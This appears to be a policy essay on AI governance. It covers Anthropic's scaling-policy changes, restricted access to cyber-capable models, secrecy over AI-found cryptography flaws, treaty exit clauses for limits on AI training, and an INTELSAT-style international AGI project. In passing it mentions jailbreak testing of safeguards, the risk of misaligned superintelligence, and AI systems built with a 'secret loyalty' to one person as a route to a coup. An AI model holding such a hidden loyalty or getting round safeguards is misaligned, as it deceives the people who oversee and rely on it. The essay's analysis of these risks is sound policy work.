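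Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI lab worthless. An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepted that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. A critic who commented on the essay on the forum LessWrong said that Anthropic staff had created this impression themselves by telling him more than a dozen times that the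 policy was binding.

Both sides can be right about the facts. The policy allowed revision, and staff oversold it. The point about rivals is also serious, since a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But if a company can withdraw a promise on its own as soon as it becomes inconvenient, the promise will probably lapse just when it would have mattered. Anthropic could have reduced this risk by requiring either several months' public notice or an outside body's consent before weakening a commitment. Either rule would have left it free to respond to competition, though more slowly.

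### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, six weeks after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally, and noted that its scaling policy had not required this. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws with almost no human help, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system.

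Anthropic chose which organizations could use the model. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model, and the terms limited everyone to cybersecurity work. In June the company added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries after discussions with its partners, the security industry and the US government, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

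The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the public. It said it could release equally strong models once it had safeguards that detected and blocked their most dangerous outputs, but it gave no date or measurable standard. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built robust enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 to everyone one week later.

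Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 automatically passed riskier requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This avoided the hard problem of telling good uses from bad ones, but it gave some legitimate researchers a worse model. Anthropic said that internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected that someone eventually would.

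The condition for wider release was therefore arguably met, in a cautious form. But Anthropic had set the condition, judged whether it was met and stood to earn money from the release. Three days later, the government disagreed with its judgment. If the company had published a pass mark in April, such as a number of hours for which independent testers had to fail, outsiders could have checked what changed between June 2 and June 9.

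Anthropic still restricts access to the models without these limits. Its arrangement for one exceptional model has become a permanent system for deciding who can use its strongest models. In October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security and life-science organizations can use its newest model of this kind.

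The capability level that separates restricted from public models also keeps changing. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while the general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Anthropic now relies on safeguards to contain a level of skill in Opus 5.5 that it recently contained by limiting access.

The monitoring that came with these models may be easier to reduce. Anthropic still keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default. It is preparing a system that would run the safety checks automatically on records in the customer's own storage, so the company would no longer need to hold them.

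### How long defenders have

A developer's restriction delays the spread of a capability but can't prevent it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" (Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that preparing then is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the capability out of the wrong hands permanently. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who develops and receives AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore want societies to also reduce the harm that widely available AI would do.

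The buffer ends at the latest when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards. This is only a forecast from a company that was urging others to hurry, and a rival that builds such a model may not publish its weights. In August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies also warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

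Keeping a restriction after attackers have an equally capable alternative can cancel its earlier benefit. Suppose a restriction prevents 3 units of harm a week until attackers have an alternative, and causes excluded users 1 unit of harm a week for as long as it lasts. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after 30 weeks and the restriction ends then, it has prevented 90 units of harm and caused 30, for a net benefit of 60. If it continues to week 90, the harm to excluded users rises to 90 and the net benefit is zero.

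The release of such a model would therefore be a good trigger for loosening restrictions. A developer could choose a test and a score in advance, then lift its restriction on that level of skill once an open-weight model reached the score. Anthropic's conditions for Mythos concerned only its own safeguards. Anthropic's restrictions on newer models could still be worthwhile, but it would have to justify them by what those models can do that the open-weight model can't.

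What defenders do with the buffer also matters more than its length. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that verifying, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. If partners find 1,250 flaws a week and fix 800, giving more organizations the model will add to the backlog unless they also help fix flaws. Delays in installing updates are a further problem. Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, so a hospital that takes a month to install an update could be exposed for nearly the whole month.

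Developers can also use the idea as an excuse for doing nothing else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, describes a similar narrow window but warns that preparation must not replace efforts to govern advanced AI.

### Large firms and governments first

Selective access gives an advantage to whoever the developer chooses. Several of the Glasswing launch partners are among the world's largest companies, and they could secure their products months before smaller rivals. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, asked who governs a coalition whose members compete with each other.

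Governments benefit too. In April, Reuters' *US security agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed an Axios report that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Reuters could not verify the report. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws would help with both.

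In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In September OpenAI planned to limit the strongest cyber capabilities of another model, Astra, to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

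Anthropic says it chooses partner organizations by how many people depend on them. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When a partner fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who uses that system is safer, including people without access to the model. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage, gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and let open-source maintainers apply for access. Willison, a software developer without access, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*.

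This is a good reason to begin with large software makers, but not to let the developer choose who gets access indefinitely. When Anthropic had admitted about 200 organizations, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. In April it had suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run such projects in the medium term, but in November it was still doing the vetting itself. Setting a date to hand over the vetting would answer the objection better than admitting another round of partners.

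### Secret flaws in the internet's cryptography

The newest restriction applies to research findings. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but did not say when the secrecy would end or who would review it.

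Anthropic had handled an earlier case differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. Secrecy is easier to defend in December because the new weaknesses concern algorithms currently in use. Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid but posed no immediate threat. The agency's assessment is a useful second opinion on the mathematics, but it does not settle how long the details should stay secret.

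The obvious time to end the secrecy is when most systems have moved to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, but they have not promised to publish the findings then, and other organizations may need much longer. Others might discover the weaknesses before then. If both labs found the same ones within a few months, a third could soon find them too, and the companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

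Outsiders cannot judge the danger. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) objects that two AI labs and the officials they consult are coming to own the knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. This objection has force because the NSA could gain from slow disclosure.

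An ordinary sunset clause would be risky because nobody can take back a published attack. But the companies could let a panel of independent cryptographers see the findings and report every six months on whether the secrecy is still justified. They could also set a date for naming the affected algorithms but keep the attack methods secret until the panel agreed to publication. System owners would then know what to replace, and people outside the two labs and the government would have a say in when the secrecy ends.

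## Exit terms in treaties and in proposed agreements to limit AI

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause partly because its rivals had made no similar promise. An international agreement could bind all the leading developers at once, but a government that signs one will want to know how it ends. Most proposals describe the restrictions in much more detail than the exit terms. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) tries to fill that gap.

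### How to judge an exit condition

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. They would relax the agreement by raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would effectively end it. The cap would slow AI progress but not stop it, because developers would keep finding ways to get better models from the same computing power. Finke also assumes that no country could switch off another's chips, so countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

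Finke judges each possible exit condition by four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the condition comes true only once the dangers of advanced AI are under control, even if companies try to satisfy its wording or someone else tries to keep the limits in place.
- Verifiability: whether every signatory can tell, from evidence it trusts, that the moment has come.
- Sovereignty: how free a country remains to leave if its view of AI changes. A country with no lawful way out may simply break the agreement.
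- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order is based on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect it to speed up economic growth substantially.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
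| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Conditions decided later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke also considers having no exit condition at all, and ending the limits once countries have created a joint AI project.

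A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but inaccurate, because negotiators choose it years before anyone knows how safety research will go. A five-year limit wastes two years of benefits if the research takes three years, and ends ten years too early if it takes fifteen. Companies that expect the limit to expire can also spend the time preparing to expand, and lobbyists know when to press governments about renewal.

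Many arms treaties let a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The country makes this decision itself, so the others learn little from its departure about whether the danger the treaty addresses has passed. North Korea invoked such a clause when it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and many members still do not accept that it has left.

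Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to measure. A council of experts could estimate the risk of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and reject the estimate. Narrower technical tests can mislead. In one trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

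Counting AI incidents looks simpler. One database listed 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a period with few or no incidents under the cap would be weak evidence about what stronger models would do without it. Finke's "medium" rating for accuracy therefore seems generous. The "high" rating for verifiability also seems generous, since it is often unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm.

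Countries can also agree to settle the conditions later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research on the ozone layer, and binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too fast to delay limits in this way, so Finke would apply them from the first day and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

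### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that combines several of these conditions. Early on, the signatories would set up an organization to propose conditions for raising the cap. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories accepted the proposal, the agreement would move into a second phase under those conditions. If not, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

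The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data center. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that used to be far behind but has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a facility for them. The signatories would want to be free of the cap before that country caught up. The fastest planned construction time for a data center using a gigawatt of power was 12 months, but Finke uses the fastest completed construction of any leading AI data center, which took about four. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had notice periods of about four months or less.

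This calculation suits a country that wants to leave, as long as it learns of the rival's project immediately. If it took two months to notice the construction, the cap would still bind it for two months after the rival was ready. The countries that stay, however, need enough time to respond to the departure. Four months is not much if the departing country already has large data centers, because it could start a huge training run on the day its notice ends.

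The renewal rule is a bigger weakness, because all of Finke's signatories, the 32 NATO members and China, would have to agree to an extension. If each had a 95% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, all 33 would agree only 18% of the time. If only the United States and China had to agree, the figure would be 90%. Governments influence each other, so the real odds would be better than 18%, but the agreement could easily lapse while the danger remained. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of signatories decide whether to move to the second phase if unanimity looked too difficult. The same rule would make sense for extensions.

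### A draft agreement with no end date

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes nearly the opposite approach. They want to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than people until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

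The draft also bans research that would lead toward superintelligence, because a cap on computing power weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at an unchanged cap would achieve what had taken 243 times as much computing at the start. The trend would probably slow if researchers could not run large experiments, but a cap like Finke's, without limits on research, might still allow substantial progress before its first expiry date.

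This agreement would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Amending it would take a consensus of its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. After extraordinary events, a country could leave by giving 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months it would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If the country later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

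A country could therefore leave the agreement but would not regain the freedom to build advanced AI. If the other countries can enforce this restriction, it removes most of the benefit of leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem of enforcement, citing North Korea, which accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

They leave the conditions for lifting the limits open, but suggest several:

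- a record over several years of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- an internationally monitored AI project

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and power concentration first. These conditions come closer to the real goal than a date does, but none has a measurable threshold yet. In terms of the two-period example, Finke's agreement makes it easier to end a harmful limit (a higher r) but also easier to lose a useful one (a higher q). The draft by Scher and colleagues lowers both r and q.

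### How three arms treaties ended

None of the treaties Finke surveyed specified a goal that would end the treaty once met. Their exit clauses mainly deal with countries that want to leave before a treaty has achieved its purpose.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States and the British Empire to 525,000 tons each, Japan's to 315,000, and those of France and Italy to 175,000 each. The treaty would last at least until the end of 1936, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Any member could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice.

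Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934 (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*), two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the first opportunity. The Japanese ambassador said that his government wanted to abolish the fixed ratios between navies and did not intend to expand its own navy (Saito, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Britain began building two battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the treaty expired. That November Japan began building the *Yamato*, which far exceeded the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons per ship. The Japanese navy had started designing it while the treaty was still in force.

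The two years' notice gave the other navies warning, but every navy could also use the time to prepare. The treaty's rules on scrapping probably did more to slow the race. Members had to sink their surplus battleships, break them up or turn them into targets, so nobody could bring back the old fleets in 1937, and new ships took years to build. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause when no outside country is close to building advanced AI. The treaty seems to be weak support for this, since any member could end it for everyone and one did so as soon as it could.

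The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defenses against nuclear missiles. It had no end date, but either country could leave after extraordinary events, with six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. He argued that the treaty made it harder to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War. The United States left in June 2002. Russia had no power to dispute whether the events were extraordinary enough. Despite its unlimited term, the treaty could end on shorter notice than the Washington treaty, which had an expiry date but required two years' notice.

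New START took effect in February 2011 for ten years and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each on long-range missiles and bombers. It allowed an extension of up to five years, and the two governments agreed to the full five in February 2021, the month it was due to expire, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations. Shortly before the treaty expired, Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) judged that each side still expected the other to respect the limits, and that this expectation influenced what both did.

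In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, though without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump wanted a better treaty. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal, but China refused to negotiate. Six months after New START expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant argued in a headline that the American "best" had become the enemy of the good (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Talks had still not begun in late September, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*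 (DeCamp, 2026).

After New START expired, Russia's foreign minister announced on February 11 that his country would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did. But the two sides no longer had the inspections and data exchanges that could reassure them, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, warns that each may now plan for the worst. Both also have warheads in storage, and Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, told senators that Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States if an arms race began.

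Finke's agreement could also expire without a successor after seven years, once it had used its two-year extension. Its new organization would start work on the next phase at the beginning rather than near the deadline, but New START's parties had fifteen years to negotiate a successor, so time alone is not enough.

### The Iran agreement and its way back

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to make sanctions relief reversible. In exchange for that relief, Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear program. The restrictions would expire in stages. UN limits on arms sales would end after five years and those on missiles after eight, while Iran would cap uranium enrichment at 3.67% for 15 years. Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the agreement, would expire after ten years, on October 18, 2025.

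Normally, any of the Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231 got round this with a procedure known as "snapback":

1. A country in the agreement notifies the Council that Iran is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the sanctions relief.
3. If it does not, the earlier sanctions return automatically.

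The veto thus favored sanctions. Russia and China could not block their return, while Britain, France and the United States could each veto a resolution to prevent it. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* calls the mechanism unique.

France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on August 28, 2025. Mishra (2025) reports that on September 19 a resolution to continue the relief got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and also got four votes, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on September 27, three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. The three governments had a reason to act before that deadline, because afterward they would have needed a new resolution that Russia or China could veto.

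The procedure brought the earlier resolutions back into legal force, including their arms embargo, asset freezes, travel bans, restrictions on ballistic missiles and ban on enriching uranium (RFE/RL, *Last-Minute Bid By Russia, China To Give Iran 6 More Months Fails*, 2025). It also revived the Council committee that oversees the sanctions and authorized a panel of experts to monitor them.

The snapback did not restore agreement among the major powers. Russia and China maintain that it never legally happened, and in June 2026 the permanent members were still arguing over whether the sanctions existed (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). The UN secretary-general proposed members for the expert panel, but they never won approval. Although the sanctions could return without a vote, extending the mandate of the panel that would monitor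 them required one. Russia and China vetoed the extension on September 17, 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The mandate expired nine days later, and the panel never started work.

A legal procedure also could not undo what Iran had built and learned. Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, and inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025. According to a United Nations record of the debate, China's delegate blamed the breakdown on the American withdrawal from the agreement in 2018. He argued that American sanctions had deprived Iran of the promised economic benefits and left it no choice but to reduce its compliance. A party that loses the benefits of an agreement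 has less reason to keep its commitments, and restoring sanctions does not give it a new reason to do so.

A snapback rule could be useful for a cap on AI training. If governments raised the cap and later reconsidered, it would fall again unless they voted to keep it high, so a single country could not keep the higher limit in place. The rule would stop new training runs above the restored cap but would not remove models that developers had already trained, especially if they had published the weights. Raising the cap in small steps would limit these irreversible effects. Governments should also appoint the monitors before raising the cap.

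### Preparing to race when the limit ends

A cap on training can limit how much computing power developers use while the supply keeps growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year under a five-year cap. On the day the cap ends, developers could do training runs 32 times as large as before. Without a cap, they would have approached that size gradually, with more chances to notice problems. If governments instead doubled the cap on the expiry date and every six months after that, the same increase would take two years.

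An end date can also weaken compliance before it arrives, though a believable prospect of renewal helps to prevent this. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 unit a month to each country, and if one is caught cheating, the others leave and it loses those benefits. If cheating brings a one-time gain of 6 units, it becomes worthwhile when fewer than six months remain. A rival that expects this has a reason to cheat even earlier. A 50% chance of a two-year extension adds 12 units to what a cheater would lose, which is enough to deter cheating until the last day. With the 18% chance calculated for Finke's 33 signatories, the extension adds only about 4.4 units, and cheating is worthwhile in the last seven weeks.

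How quickly countries could race also depends on what they still own. The Washington treaty required countries to destroy ships, while New START let them keep warheads in storage. Scher and colleagues' draft moves AI chips into monitored facilities but lets people keep using them to run existing AI systems, so a country that took back control of its chips could move quickly. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more. But people would then lose much of the AI they already use, a very large sacrifice for a limit that might turn out to be unnecessary.

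### The worry that a pause becomes permanent

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives critics of a pause good reasons for concern. If the United States and China each had a 70% chance of accepting that advanced AI had become safe, and decided independently, both would accept it only 49% of the time. A government that was behind in AI might refuse just to keep its rival from pulling ahead. The ban on research could also slow the work needed to show that stronger systems are safe. An international body would track chips and inspect data centers, governments would question researchers, and the officials involved could lose jobs and influence if the limits ended. Finke also warns that some people might spend resources on keeping an agreement after AI had become safe. Everyone else would then go without the medicines and economic growth that advanced AI might have brought.

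A limit can become permanent without anyone acting in bad faith. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That was probably right for nuclear weapons, because their spread offers few benefits to weigh against the danger, but a permanent limit on AI could prevent much greater benefits.

The best case for a long pause is that nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Governments could end a long pause early if the research went well, but they could not undo the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also argue that the current path carries a greater risk of permanent authoritarian rule than a pause does, because a company might build a superintelligence that obeys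 between one and ten people, who could then keep power for good. They concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

This argument from irreversibility is strong, but it depends on the pause continuing to work. If a secret project had a 3% chance of succeeding each year, its cumulative chance of success would reach 14% over five years and 60% over thirty. The people running it would already be breaking the rules, which suggests that they would also be less cautious. Scher and colleagues recognize that governments may one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

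Governments could reduce the permanence problem by giving the cap and the powers used to enforce it different exit terms. The cap could stay in place until governments agreed to raise it, while the powers to question researchers and restrict their work would expire every three years unless renewed. Monitoring of large chip clusters would have to last as long as the cap, because nobody could check compliance without it. If governments failed to renew the powers over researchers, they would lose some ability to stop dangerous research, but the limit on the largest training runs would remain.

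## Putting advanced AI development under one temporary project

Governments could also try to control advanced AI by building it themselves in a single project and barring companies and member countries from competing with it. This would end much of the racing between developers and give officials one project to oversee. But the people running the project would control the strongest AI systems in the world and might refuse to give up that control. Some supporters therefore propose a temporary arrangement based on INTELSAT, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. INTELSAT began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the United States a majority of the votes, and in 1971 the United States agreed to give up that majority.

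### The case for one project

A project with no close rival can stop to fix a safety problem with little risk of being overtaken. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable once AI systems start to improve their own successors rapidly. A single developer could also delay the most dangerous uses of AI and work on beneficial ones first.

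Centralizing might also reduce the number of chances for a disaster. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% risk of losing control of a superhuman system. The chance that at least one loses control is 23%, compared with 5% for a single project that is equally careful. A single project might be less careful, but it would have to be more than four times as dangerous as each company before centralizing increased the total risk. In reality, the companies use similar methods, so their risks are not independent and the advantage of centralizing would be smaller than in this example.

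### The case against it

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar describe how concentrating power in a single project could make a coup easier. Fewer outside experts could detect a "secret loyalty", where an AI system serves one person while appearing to serve everyone, so it would be easier to give a system one. Advanced AI might also do work that coup leaders have always needed willing soldiers and officials to do.

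Governments could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and barring the project from political lobbying. Davidson and Hadshar have not seen a plan that seems nearly robust enough. Competing companies have to sell access to survive, but a monopoly would do so only because a policy required it, and a policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

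The security benefits are uncertain too, because a very large project would have many people and buildings to secure and might provoke attacks before its defenses were ready.

The case for accepting more concentrated power depends largely on how dangerous misalignment is. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, and they think governments could regulate several companies well enough to limit the harm from racing. Someone who put the risk at 50% and expected regulation to fail could accept the rest of their analysis and still want one project.

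Supporters' best reply is that the realistic alternative may concentrate power even more. If one government or company would otherwise dominate AI, a project run by several governments would at least spread control. Forethought's 2026 proposal adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, and that each partner would insist on protection against the others. It tentatively ranks an international project above an American project, a UN-led project or regulated private companies.

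Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralization is inevitable. They point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market has room for a second developer. They also note that governments can get involved through ordinary defense contracts. In their reply, supporters also assume that the weaker partners could hold the strongest one to its promises.

### How INTELSAT began

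In 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite communications system, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. It sought partners because it wanted to win over developing countries and needed other countries to build or permit ground stations. Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962, and the first governments signed the interim agreements in August 1964.

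The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. New members reduced the existing members' shares, but they could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share stayed above half. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the satellites.

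The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite and the budget, needed 12.5 percentage points on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European member also had to agree. If the members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but could not block them if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States.

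The interim agreement also set a timetable for its own replacement. The members' committee had to submit a report recommending permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of that report. The members aimed to have the new arrangements in force by January 1970, but the interim agreement would continue until they took effect. Because the agreement had a review clause and no sunset clause, a member that liked the interim terms could gain by stalling.

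### Why the United States accepted fewer votes

The talks opened in February 1969, when INTELSAT had about 69 members. In a draft for the US delegation dated the day before, COMSAT (1969) pointed out that the interim agreements had no rules on the rights of members that chose not to continue, or on how rights would pass to new members. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, recalled in an interview for COMSAT History that they wanted a truly international organization rather than one dominated by the United States. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971. It took effect in February 1973, three years late.

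The permanent *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) replaced the committee with a board whose governors each represented a member or a group of members.

| | Interim agreements of 1964 | Permanent agreements of 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% at first, always above half | At most 40% |
| Major decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 after a delay | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
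| Management | COMSAT | COMSAT until 1979, then INTELSAT's own staff |
| Members' separate international systems | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

With 40% of the votes, the United States could still stop the other members from reaching a two-thirds majority. But a decision also passed if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies to block a decision it could previously have blocked alone.

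The United States could have refused these terms, because the permanent agreement needed the approval of members holding at least two-thirds of the votes under the old one, and it held more than half. Forethought explains that it accepted them as part of a trade made in 1964, when it promised later negotiations in return for a quick agreement and early control. The Americans expected their technological lead to shrink anyway, and they cared most about the early choices. They wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations, so that poorer countries could join. The likely alternative was a system owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have used satellites in lower orbits and mainly served rich countries. INTELSAT achieved global coverage with geostationary satellites in 1969.

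They also needed their partners, because an international call requires a ground station at each end. Keeping control against everyone else's wishes would also have damaged the goodwill the project was meant to win.

The United States still bargained hard over rival systems. According to a document in the National Archives, one American official recommended that COMSAT vote against a proposal to let Europeans set up a regional system without INTELSAT's approval. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, so the United States could hold back competitors by refusing to launch their satellites. But it agreed to limit its use of that power. In a letter described by the US State Department, it promised Europeans that it would launch their separate satellites if INTELSAT had made no negative finding, regardless of how the United States had voted.

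INTELSAT was slow to change. By the 1990s, cables and other satellite systems had taken much of its business, and the US government wanted more competition. But Gleason, an American telecommunications official, testified in 1997 that the restructuring talks had not gone quickly or smoothly, partly because many members liked things as they were. INTELSAT became a private company in 2001.

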